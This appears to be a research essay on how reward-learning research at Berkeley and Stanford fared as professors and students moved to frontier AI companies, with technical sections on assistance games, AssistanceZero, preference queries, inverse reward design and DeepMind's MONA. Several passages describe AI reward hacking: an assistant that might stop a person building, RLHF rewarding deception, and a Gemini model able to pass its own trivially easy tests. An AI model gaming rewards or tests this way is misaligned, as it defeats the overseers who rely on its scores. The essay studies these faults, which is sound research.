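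ILIAD has no earlier figures for comparison because Sadigh's first doctoral students graduated in 2022. The CHAI rows include some of InterACT's students but omit others, such as Andreea Bobu, who finished with Dragan in 2023 and now teaches at MIT. The table therefore understates the number of students who became professors, though probably not by many.

Nine of the 19 went to frontier developers. Michael Dennis, Lauffer and Sundaresan joined Google DeepMind, while Watkins, Sam Toyer and Zhu joined OpenAI. Minae Kwon and Andy Shih went to Anthropic, and Milli is at Meta. Three others left academia for non-profits that work on AI safety, where they may still contribute to public research. Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Lawrence Chan went to METR, which tests what AI models can do.

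The advisers' moves explain very little of this. Russell stayed at Berkeley, but his students Toyer, Emmons, Zhu and Lauffer went to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kwon and Shih joined Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, before Sadigh's leave. DeepMind hires widely from nearby groups, so Dragan's presence there may not be what drew people. Stanford IRIS Lab's *Lab Members* lists the doctoral graduates of a neighbouring robot-learning group. The first ten all went to companies or founded startups, including three who went to Google DeepMind.

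BAIR's class of 2026 shows the same pattern across a wider range of subjects. Of its 37 members, 23 gave a next step. Four were going only to universities, and Haozhi Qi had both a job at Amazon and a faculty post at Chicago. Nearly all the others were joining or starting companies, though two described their plans too vaguely to classify. This is only one class, and 14 members gave no destination, but the pattern is consistent with national data for 2022, when about 71% of new AI PhDs went into industry.

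Companies also seem to be hiring researchers earlier in their careers. In their working paper on 42,000 AI researchers, Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) find that industry increasingly attracts younger and foreign-born researchers, and that researchers increasingly work at large, established firms. The pay gap at the very top has grown fivefold since 2001. A reward-learning student would face these incentives whether or not her adviser took leave.

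### What do students lose when a professor leaves?

Startups founded by students offer indirect evidence of how much they learned, which counts of graduates can't show. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Journal of Finance, 2024), Gofman and Jin studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from the affected universities founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them.

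It is hard to be sure that the departures caused the fall in startups founded by graduates. A technology company that opens a large office near a university might hire some of its professors and also offer graduates such good salaries that fewer of them start companies. The number of startups would then fall after the professors left, even if their leaving had no effect. A university in decline could produce the same pattern by losing its best professors and its most ambitious students at the same time. Gofman and Jin report additional evidence that such hidden changes, in the city or at the university, are unlikely to explain their results.

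According to *The AI brain drain*, a Simon Business School article about the study's first draft, the effect was strongest among students who enrolled after the professor had left. This counts against the idea that professors mainly harm startups by hiring their own students into the companies they join. It fits Gofman and Jin's preferred explanation, that later students learn less about AI and so lack knowledge that founders need to start companies and raise money. The effect was also largest for PhD students.

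Dragan and Sadigh resemble the professors in the study in some ways. The effect was significant for departures from top universities and for specialists in deep learning. If it holds here too, it should appear among students who arrive after their professor has left. A student who started a five-year doctorate at Berkeley in autumn 2024 would finish in 2029, so the doctorates awarded in 2025 and 2026 can't show whether the supply of well-trained researchers will suffer.

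The number of startups is a poor measure of safety research. It includes a graduate who founds a company to sell chatbots, but not one who finds a serious fault in a widely used reward model. It might also exclude Gleave's non-profit, which employs safety researchers. Safety research could even grow while the number of startups fell, if students who would have founded companies joined safety teams instead.

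The departures also happened before ChatGPT, when AI students depended more on what professors at their own university knew. Students today can download strong models, watch lectures from elsewhere and get help from an AI system, so losing one professor might harm them less. But the most advanced work is now less public, so a professor who can explain it may be more valuable. The study can't show which of these changes matters more. I expect its mechanism, lost knowledge, is more likely to hold today than its estimate of the size of the effect.

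### Can a professor work for both?

In 2018 David Forsyth and two of Dragan's Berkeley colleagues, Benjamin Recht and Alexei Efros, published *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*, an essay against joint appointments at universities and companies. Yann LeCun, then a professor at New York University and Facebook's chief AI scientist, was among those who defended such appointments.

Yue (2023), who studied AI researchers affiliated with both a university and a company, writes that a company can steer research towards applied problems that are good for its business but less useful to science. It can also provide money, data, engineers and technical problems that a university researcher might otherwise never come across. A student might gain better data while losing some freedom to choose what to do with it.

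An adviser who manages safety teams at a company has less time to meet with students and can't discuss some of her work with them. But she knows which problems come up in widely used systems, and without her advice a student might spend three years on a problem that no longer matters. Whether that knowledge makes up for the lost time probably depends on how far along the student is. Missed meetings may hurt a new student who needs help finding a research question more than one who is writing up.

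The reward-learning cases partly support both sides. Sadigh stopped lecturing, as critics of divided posts might have predicted, but she kept advising, and her three final-year students finished on time. Dragan also kept publishing with her students. An older case favours the defenders too, since it shows that a period at a company needn't end a professor's supervision. Abbeel, a Berkeley professor since 2008, worked as a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. Watkins started her doctorate in 2019 with him as one of her advisers, and two more of his students are on the 2026 thesis list.

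A list of theses can't show whether an adviser's employer affects her students' work, because it leaves out the projects the students dropped or never proposed.

Leave can also delay a professor's replacement, a problem separate from divided loyalty. The department normally keeps her post for her, so it may have nobody new to admit students in her field. Her current students are better off if she takes leave and continues to advise them, but future students might be better off if she resigned and the department hired someone else in reward learning. The department could just as well use the post for another subject, though. A two-year leave does limited harm to future students, but one with no public end date, like Dragan's, could do more. Simon Business School notes that the first draft of Gofman and Jin's study left open whether professors who depart completely do more damage than those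 who keep a link to their university.

The reward-learning cases can't settle the disagreement in Fortune's 2025 report about whether joint posts are becoming rarer. Dragan and Sadigh kept their university posts, but they were already established, and a company might not offer the same terms to a less well-known professor. Qi, a new PhD, has plans for both Amazon and Chicago, but may hold the jobs one after the other, as Fisac did at Waymo and Princeton.

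### Who trains the next researchers?

New professors from the same groups are the most direct replacements. Bıyık took a faculty post at the University of Southern California in 2023, after a doctorate with Sadigh and a postdoc with Russell and Dragan. Yuchen Cui, a postdoc in Sadigh's group until 2024, went to the University of California, Los Angeles. Bobu spent a year at The AI Institute, a research organisation, before becoming an assistant professor at MIT in 2024, according to her CV. At least three people trained by Dragan or Sadigh have therefore started as professors since 2022, compared with two professors who are wholly or partly on leave.

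The field may now have more potential advisers than before. But an assistant professor starts with no students, and Sadigh's first doctoral students graduated five years after she finished her own PhD. On the same timetable, Bobu and Cui would graduate their first PhD students around 2029. They will also have to raise money and win tenure in the meantime, so they can't immediately do everything an established professor does.

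At Berkeley, advisers other than Dragan have taken on some of the training of new researchers. Klein, who co-supervised Lin, also advised Eve Fleisig, who treats disagreement between users' preferences as useful information for training language models. Fleisig is going to Princeton as a postdoc. Jacob Steinhardt, whose interests include reward hacking, advised Alexander Pan's 2026 thesis on misalignment in AI agents.

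CHAI relies on its doctoral students and postdocs to train newcomers. It lists five postdocs working with Russell, and most interns whose biographies mention a supervisor worked with a postdoc or doctoral student. Gleave supervised three interns on learned rewards while he was a student. One was Erik Jenner, who returned in 2022 to start a doctorate with Russell. At least four of the ten students who started at CHAI from 2022 on had interned there. Russell (2023) writes in *Progress Report* that gifts from independent donors support the centre, so it needn't depend on a frontier developer to pay for this training.

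Having doctoral students supervise interns is efficient, but when those students leave, the lab loses supervisors too. When Gleave left in 2023, CHAI lost both a researcher and someone who could introduce beginners to reward learning. The same happens whenever a student who supervises interns moves to a company, and admitting fewer doctoral students would leave fewer people to take over.

Companies train students too. Bıyık spent part of 2021 at Google adapting his methods for learning from people for use in recommender systems, and Bobu interned at the chipmaker NVIDIA that summer. People also move from companies to universities. Michelle Li worked on reward learning and driving simulations at Waymo for two years before starting her Berkeley doctorate in 2024. These placements give students access to problems and equipment their universities lack, though the company decides what they may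 publish about its systems.

Fellowships offer a shorter route into research. MATS pairs people who want to work on AI safety with experienced researchers, and Filan became a research manager there after studying with Russell. The ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* (2024) includes Stephen Casper, a doctoral student of Hadfield-Menell's at MIT who had earlier worked at CHAI. A few months with a mentor like Casper can teach someone to run experiments and help them get a first job, but Sadigh's students usually had five years to choose a problem, get it wrong and try again. Fellowships also still depend on universities to train the mentors.

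## Which university research agendas lost their leaders?

None of the three main university agendas in reward learning has lost all its senior researchers to companies. Stuart Russell still leads work on assistance games at Berkeley, and the largest experiment in that work came out after Anca Dragan had joined Google DeepMind. By about two years before Dorsa Sadigh's leave, her Stanford group was doing little research on which preference questions a robot should ask. Dragan's move may have had the most effect on research modeling how people err when they give feedback, but language models were changing that research too.

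| Agenda | Leaders in 2021 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Russell and Dragan, Berkeley | Russell is still at Berkeley; Jaime Fernández Fisac works on them at Princeton |
| Informative preference questions | Sadigh and her student Erdem Bıyık, Stanford | Bıyık is a professor at the University of Southern California; Sadigh's group works mostly on other topics |
| Models of human error | Dragan, Berkeley | No obvious single leader; several of her former students are professors |

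### Assistance games

Russell's September 2020 plans for CHAI put the basic theory of assistance games first. In these games, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. According to Russell, by 2022 researchers had extended the theory to machines that obey only some orders, people who are unsure what they want, and people whose feedback is noisy or incomplete.

The agenda had already spread beyond Berkeley when Dragan moved to a company, since Hadfield-Menell was at MIT and Fisac at Princeton. Russell stayed at Berkeley, but much of his group works on related problems. Of the four postdocs of his whose interests CHAI describes, Khanh Nguyen is probably closest to the agenda, studying how machines can ask people questions when unsure. Ben Plaut works on how models handle unfamiliar inputs, Michael Cohen on agents that might escape human control, and Cameron Allen mainly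 on reinforcement learning and planning.

For years the main obstacle was computation. Solving an assistance game means finding a good action for every possible history of what the machine and the person have done. Some actions are worth taking only because the person's response will reveal something, so the machine has to plan for how its beliefs will change. Malik and colleagues greatly reduced the computation required in 2018, but their method still needed an explicit list of goals. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), most earlier work used about ten possible goals or fewer, on small grids, with tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

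The machine also needs a model of the person. Someone who breaks a block in a building game may be correcting a mistake or making room for something else, and a machine that misreads her will help with the wrong thing. RLHF avoids this problem because it treats human judgements as data and doesn't have to predict how a person will react to the machine.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues built a game in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house in Minecraft. The world has 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Players can move, place a block or break one, which gives more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The plans come from houses that people built for an earlier study, and there are around 10^400 possible plans.

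They wanted a game that university labs could afford to use, and their simulator runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. They also wanted a game where an assistant could be useful at different levels of knowledge. The assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

Each correct block placed or broken earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. The assistant can therefore expect to gain points from placing a block only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. At the start of training its guesses are nearly all wrong, so it most easily learns to do nothing.

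This happened with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. A simulated person working alone finished 70.8% of the house with 200 block actions. The person and a basic PPO assistant together finished 71.6% with 203, but the assistant contributed nothing. The best of many PPO variants built 7.2% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make training easier with that variant, which rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, but this created a new reward misspecification. They warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the building itself.

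They suspected that PPO failed because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, from a very noisy score. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which plans by simulating sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the game's rules and scoring, but an assistant has to predict what the person will do next and whether a block belongs in the house.

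A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, the reward still to come, the block that belongs in each position, and the person's next action. The search then works as follows:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that look good or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions and works out how the world would change.
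3. It estimates the reward by averaging over what the plan might be. If the network gives an 80% chance that a position should hold stone and a 20% chance that it should be empty, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't tried before, asks the network how much reward remains from there, and uses the answer to update its estimates for the earlier actions.

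After many such simulations, the assistant tends to take the action the search tried most often. During training, it plays many games with a simulated person, and the network learns from the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the person's actions and the actual plan.

The network predicts ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in all. Because the score adds up block by block, these are enough to calculate the expected score without listing the 10^400 plans. It isn't obvious how to do the same for a goal whose score doesn't add up this way, such as writing a persuasive essay.

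AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair finished 79.8% of the plan. Once trained, the assistant did just as well without the search, so extra computation at run time doesn't explain its advantage over PPO. In a smaller test, a version without memory contributed nothing, presumably because much of the evidence about the plan lies in the person's earlier actions.

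Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more capable simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's actions and acted only when confident, much like an autocomplete tool. Another started from the same model and learned to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the first stage of training InstructGPT.

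| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete-style | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that assistance games are better than RLHF, because the comparison didn't include a full RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues left one out because people would have had to judge single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is better than a step up. Some of the gap may also come from a difference in data, since the imitation assistant had only nine recorded games with a human expert to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as its designers chose.

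They also ran a study with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times, once alone and once with each of three assistants, in varying order and without knowing which assistant was which. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others. The sample was small, but these were the first results to suggest that a method for assistance games this large could help real people.

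All eight authors gave Berkeley as their only affiliation. Dragan, the last author, was by then at Google DeepMind, and there is no record of a company post for the other seven. A philanthropic grant to CHAI, a National Science Foundation grant to Dragan and student fellowships funded the work. ML Anthology's *Laidlaw, Cassidy* page lists a workshop version from 2024, so part of the work probably predates Dragan's move. But she stayed involved until publication, and her National Science Foundation grant continued to support her students.

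### Assistance games after AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues ended with a proposal for language models. Messages would replace blocks, a second language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the assistant had achieved the user's goal. For a programming assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests that the user can't see. Training would then reward the assistant for finding bugs that the user hadn't noticed, whereas training on the user's approval rewards it only for satisfying her.

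*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a similar idea. It expresses the user's possible intentions in ordinary language and treats a conversation as an assistance game that either side can end. The assistant weighs what it could learn from a question when deciding, for example, whether to make coffee or ask first. The simulated users in the tests differ from the assistant's model of the user, which makes the tests more realistic because no company has a perfect model of its customers.

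Other researchers have recently looked for games that are easier to solve. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the person can reveal her goal with a single action. Suppose she wants to build one of two towers, and either can start equally well with a red or a blue block. A robot that assumes she is only trying to build efficiently learns nothing from her choice. But if she chooses red to signal one tower, and the robot expects her to signal, it knows her goal at once and can plan as if it had always known. The approach depends on people signalling in the way the robot expects, and so far it has been tested only on a simple block-building example.

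*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who both learn through repeated interaction. It bounds their regret, meaning the reward they lose compared with a good pair of strategies. Part of that loss depends on how often the person's strategy changes, because the assistant has to adjust each time. The algorithms are efficient and don't use the central planner that made the original method require so much computation.

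*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises an objection that none of this answers. An assistance game allows the machine to be unsure what a person's reward function is, but assumes that she has one. If some human values can't be traded off against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, she may not have one. AssistanceZero can't settle this, because every player in its experiments had a definite plan. CHAI's work on people who are unsure of their own preferences helps only partly, since it still assumes that those preferences exist. I think the objection is strongest for a general adviser and weakest for a tool with a narrow job.

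### Which question should a robot ask?

Preference learning is slow if the questions are badly chosen. Sadigh, Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia addressed this in 2017 in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their method keeps a large set of reward functions that might be right and shows the person the two options whose comparison should rule out the most.

Imagine a self-driving car that shows its owner two short drives and asks which she prefers. The car is considering 100 equally likely reward functions, which put different weights on speed, distance from other cars and staying in lane. For one pair of drives, 90 of the functions predict that she will choose A. If people never made mistakes, her answer would have a 90% chance of ruling out 10 functions and a 10% chance of ruling out 90, for an average of 18. If a pair splits the functions 50–50, her answer would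 rule out 50 whichever drive she chose, so the car should ask about that pair instead.

Because people make mistakes, an answer makes some functions less likely without ruling them out. The machine multiplies each function's probability by the chance of the observed answer under that function, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose only two equally likely functions remain. Under the first, A is better by 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the owner picks A. Under the second, B is better by 1, and the chance is 27%. If she picks A, the probability of the first function rises from 50% to 73%. With a difference of 3 in each direction, it would rise to 95%.

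So a good question divides the possibilities evenly and is also easy to answer. Two almost identical drives are hard to choose between, so the owner's answer would be close to a coin toss. Bıyık and others in Sadigh's group addressed this problem in their 2019 paper *Asking Easy Questions*. The group also worked on choosing several questions at once and on learning from rankings. In 2022 it published a software library for this kind of learning.

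The table uses the publication list of Stanford ILIAD, Sadigh's group, to show what happened next. It counts titles that contain "preference" or "reward", and titles that name a language model, a vision-language model or another large or foundation model. The last row includes one undated preprint.

| Period | Titles | "Preference" or "reward" | Language or other large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 29 | 4 | 0 |
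| 2021–22 | 48 | 7 | 0 |
| 2023–24 | 62 | 7 | 14 |
| 2025–July 2026 | 31 | 1 | 3 |

Titles are only a rough guide to what papers are about. Sorting by title misses a 2021 paper on learning what people want from their physical corrections, and it understates the move to large robot models because names such as Octo don't mention such models. Some work also appears twice in the list, first as a conference paper and later as a journal article. Of the seven preference or reward titles from 2023–24, two are journal versions of older papers and two others are about using language to specify rewards.

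The change is clear even with these flaws. The last new conference paper with "active" reward learning in its title dates from May 2023. By then the group was publishing on language models, and in 2024 it helped produce OpenVLA and Octo, two openly available models that control robots. Its 2025 and 2026 papers are mostly about collecting data for such models, learning from demonstrations and transferring skills between robots. One exception, from February 2025, uses preferences and language to make a four-legged robot's movements more expressive.

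Earlier work studied which comparison would teach a robot most about its user, but the questions have since changed. Re-Mix, a 2024 project, determines how much weight each dataset should get when training a large robot model. Stanford University reports that Re-Mix's weights did over 40% better on average than equal weights. Both lines of work involve choosing informative data, but Re-Mix doesn't try to learn what a particular person wants.

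Bıyık finished his doctorate and left the group in 2022, which may have affected the agenda more than Sadigh's leave. He is an author of 10 of the 12 papers on the list from 2018 to 2022 with "preference" or "reward" in their titles, and a topic can move to another group when the student who did most of the work on it graduates. Joey Hejna, another of Sadigh's students, continued to work on preferences, but studied how to train robots from comparisons without first fitting a reward function.

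### How do people get feedback wrong?

Reward learning usually assumes that people are noisily rational, which treats their mistakes as random. But people also make systematic errors. For example, if someone always overestimates how fast a robot can stop, asking her ten more times would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

In 2021, Dragan was the main figure in research on systematic error in human behaviour. That year she and Cassidy Laidlaw, the AssistanceZero paper's lead author, published a model of it. Sadigh's group also worked on the subject, for example in a 2020 paper on robots that collaborate with people who don't weigh risks rationally.

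In the most direct recent test, part of AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder. Two used reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently, and one of these also made random errors, roughly like those of a noisily rational model. Three imitated recordings of 18 games played by five people. The other three combined imitation with planning to choose actions that were both human-like and useful.

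The noisily rational model predicted people's actions poorly. Its prediction error implies that it typically gave a person's actual next action a probability of about five in a million, compared with about 15% for the best imitation model. (These are geometric means, so a few very surprising actions can lower them a lot.) It also built houses much faster than people did. After five minutes it had finished 96% of a house, while people had finished 42%.

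Pure imitation had the opposite fault, because small mistakes added up and the best predictor had finished only 17% by then. The best combined model reached 44%, very close to the human figure, and predicted actions almost as well as imitation did. Assistants trained with the combined models worked best across the simulated people, while those trained with the two efficient builders did worst.

A few hours of recordings thus helped more than a general formula for human error. If this holds elsewhere, researchers may increasingly learn models of people from data, and language models trained on human writing are an obvious place to start. That would change the agenda regardless of who led it. But a model that imitates people doesn't show which of their actions are mistakes, and a machine needs that information to give people what they want rather than simply what they choose.

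It is harder to say who leads this work now, and no university professor is as central to it as Dragan was in 2021. She still publishes on it with students. Laidlaw wrote a 2025 paper with Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt on training with weak supervision, according to ML Anthology, so some of the work at Berkeley continues without Dragan. Andreea Bobu at MIT and Bıyık both trained with Dragan and could take up more of it.

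### Did the leaders leave before the topics changed?

At Stanford, ILIAD's research topics changed before Sadigh's leave began, which suggests that her departure did not cause the decline. Language models first appear in the lab's paper titles in May 2023, 25 months before the leave. Because papers take time to publish, the shift probably started before or around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

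The date of Dragan's move from Berkeley is less clear. She was at DeepMind by August 2024 and may have started earlier. In February of that year, she, Russell and several students released a paper on how RLHF can reward deception when people see only part of what a system does. Russell stayed at Berkeley but was turning to questions about RLHF at the same time as Dragan, which supports the view that language models attracted researchers who stayed at universities as well as those who left.

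A professor can work with a company long before she takes leave. Three ILIAD titles from 2024 and early 2025 begin with "RT", the name of a series of robot models from Google. These titles suggest that companies were already influencing the group's topics, though they don't show where Sadigh went in 2025. The success of large models also created both the new research questions and the new jobs, so the two explanations partly overlap.

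The evidence suggests that language models were the main cause of the decline in research on preference questions at Stanford, though Bıyık's graduation was also important. Research on assistance games didn't decline in the same way. Its experiments have become more ambitious since 2024, and language models gave assistance games a new use. The evidence that a departure did damage is strongest in the study of human error, but it rests mostly on Dragan's importance in 2021 rather than on a measured fall in output.

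### What happens when a field loses a star?

Sudden deaths are better evidence than job moves of how losing a leader affects a field, because their timing has little to do with the state of the research. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published 5% to 8% less on average, adjusted for quality, and the decline was lasting.

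*Superstar Extinction* concludes that losing a star scientist mostly hurts people who work on similar questions, and that working nearby or knowing the star well matters less. By this logic, a student who models human error would lose more from Dragan's absence than a Berkeley colleague in another part of robotics.

In a 2019 follow-up, Azoulay and others studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died early. They compared publications and funding in these subfields, before and after the death, with those in similar subfields whose leaders were still alive. If both kinds of subfield were growing at the same rate beforehand, a later difference between them probably comes from the death. After a leader died, her collaborators published much less in the subfield, but scientists who had never worked with her moved in. A leader can therefore help her collaborators while discouraging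 outsiders, perhaps because outsiders don't want to challenge her or because her circle decides which questions matter.

A leave of absence affects collaborators and outsiders less than a death does. Dragan still writes papers with students and holds grants, so her collaborators lose only some of her time. She also keeps her post and her standing in the field, so outsiders may see less room to enter it. Because she chose when to go, whatever led her to leave might also have caused the changes that followed.

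A professor on leave at a company still has ideas, but her employer may keep some of them private, and her students may follow her into the same kind of work. The studies of deaths can't measure either effect. They also cover scientists in other disciplines, where the pace of research and the role of companies may be quite different.

Even if the 5% to 8% figure applied exactly, the loss would be almost impossible to detect in a group this small. ILIAD lists 19 papers for 2025, so the expected loss would be one or two a year. The count normally varies by more than that, as it did between 2022, with 22 papers, and 2023, with 32.

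## Which ideas about faulty reward functions reached company safety teams?

Google DeepMind's safety teams work on the gap between the reward people specify and the one they intend, which Berkeley's reward-learning researchers also studied. But there is no clear case of a researcher moving after 2022 and bringing a specific solution from a university. The best candidate is MONA, a DeepMind training method whose senior author had studied faulty rewards at Berkeley. MONA draws at least as much on other sources, and its designers advised against using it on the systems of the time.

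### A test for a carried idea

Similar work at a university and a company is weak evidence that someone carried ideas from one to the other, since both groups may have read the same papers. A stricter test requires that the same person worked on the idea in both places, that the company's work cites or plainly extends the earlier work, and that the company documents its use of the idea. An idea that fails this test may still have reached the company through a published paper, which would not require a researcher to move.

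Companies have described their use of RLHF in detail, but researchers who moved after 2022 could not have brought it to them, because companies already had it by 2017. This includes Dragan, even though she has worked on learning preferences both at a university and at a company.

Two other ideas deal more directly with faulty rewards. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine should treat a written reward function as evidence about the reward its designer intended. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed training a system so that later rewards can't encourage it to take early steps toward exploiting a faulty reward.

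| Idea | Same person in both places | Company work cites or extends the university work | Company documents its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | No, companies built on their own 2017 method | Yes |
| Inverse reward design | Yes | Not established | Not established |
| MONA | In part | In part | Only in experiments |

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects only dirt paths and grass, so she rewards fast progress and penalises crossing grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she hadn't considered. Because its software can only recognise dirt, grass and targets, it gives the lava a meaningless label and an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive into it.

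Their solution is to treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, just as inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's behaviour as evidence. They assume that she is a noisily rational designer. The better a reward function makes the robot behave in the world she has in mind, the more likely she is to write it:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

w\* stands for the weights Alice truly gives to features such as grass and distance, w̃ for the weights she wrote down, and M for the training world she had in mind. φ(ξ) counts the features along a route ξ, so w\* · φ(ξ) is the route's true value to her. E is the average over the routes the robot would take in M if it followed w̃. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards, and if it were zero, she would choose them at random.

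Suppose β is 1 and Alice could have written only two reward functions: one that penalises grass, which sends the robot round the lawn in the training world, and one that ignores grass, which sends it across. If she cares about the lawn, going round is worth 5 to her and going across is worth 3, so the chance that she writes the penalty is e^5/(e^5 + e^3), or 88%. If she doesn't care, going round is still worth 5 but going across is worth 6, so the chance is 27%. A robot that initially assigned a 50% probability to her caring would raise it to 77% after seeing that she wrote the penalty.

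The same calculation leaves the robot as unsure about lava as it was at the start. The training world has no lava, so how much Alice values each route doesn't depend on whether she fears lava or likes it. Her choice is therefore equally probable under every possible weight on lava.

Being unsure of lava's value isn't enough to keep a robot out of it. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes eight. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the direct route is worth −4, 6 or 16, for an average of 6, while the detour is always worth 2. A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst case, so it would take the detour for 2 rather than risk −4 on the direct route.

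They tested this on simulated maps that were 5% lava, using reward functions meant for maps with only dirt, grass and targets. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when a robot had no lava detector and saw each square as 50 sensor readings. Avoiding lava was harder when a classifier first sorted the squares into familiar types, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

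Inverse reward design also helped with a simple kind of reward hacking. In that test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target. A robot that took its reward function literally followed whichever sensor it relied on. A robot using inverse reward design had no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it went to a square that both identified as the target.

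The same caution would keep a robot away from a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out how it would behave under many reward functions she might have written. The experiments used only simple, linear reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to improving the method. A year later, in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the robot ask her to compare reward functions, choosing the questions it would learn most from. Their version substantially outperformed the original in tests.

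A language model's reward model may give arbitrary scores to text unlike anything its raters judged, much as Alice's software does with lava. Developers often respond with KL-regularisation, which penalises the language model for behaving too differently from an earlier version of itself. This also discourages it from producing unfamiliar text, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the size of the difference isn't directly connected to how dangerous the behaviour is.

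Dragan, Milli and Abbeel co-wrote "Inverse Reward Design" and could have taken the idea to a company. The MONA paper deals with the same kind of fault and cites three other papers that Dragan co-wrote, but it doesn't cite "Inverse Reward Design".

### From robot arms to Gemini

Dragan says she brought to DeepMind the question of what a machine should optimise. In the summary of her July 2025 lecture, she traces it to an intuition in graduate school that became a central pursuit once she had her own lab.

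In another talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she recalls steering a robot as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon by moving in front of a Kinect, Microsoft's motion-sensing camera. The robot tried to work out from her movements which object she wanted it to pick up.

This was already a way of inferring what a person wants, but she wasn't yet worried about machines pursuing the wrong objective. As she explains in *Optimized Misalignment*, robots then failed at much simpler tasks, such as picking up an object without hitting anything. Researchers pretended that the reward function "falls from the sky". Around the time she started at Berkeley, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it became clear that machines were getting better at optimising whatever objective people gave them.

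A better optimiser makes a badly chosen objective more dangerous. UC Tech News reports that Dragan illustrated this with *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the Disney cartoon in which an enchanted broom floods a room because the spell didn't specify when it should stop pouring water.

The best evidence for Dragan's account may be the abstract of her talk *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, which introduces her only as a Berkeley professor and probably predates her move. In it, she says that the reward models used for large pretrained models fail to capture people's values because they learn confounding variables, which are easier to pick up, and because they misinterpret feedback. (For example, a reward model might learn that people like long answers when they actually liked thorough ones.) She then asks how lessons from robotics might carry over. So she was probably applying her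 robotics research to language models before she worked on Gemini.

When she introduces her technical work on reward modelling in *Optimized Misalignment*, she says she is putting her "Berkeley hat on". This is good evidence for the first part of the test, but it doesn't identify a method she brought with her.

### How MONA works

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues, all at DeepMind, wanted a method that would still help if nobody noticed the hacking. They focused on multi-step hacks, in which an early action serves only to make a high score possible later.

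Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. With r₁ as the reward for the current step, r₂ for the next and so on, it trains the system to choose actions that maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is the discount factor. MONA trains each action on just two terms:

r_I + r_A

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains a system on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what actually happens. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer when the system takes it.

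In their coding experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivially easy tests.

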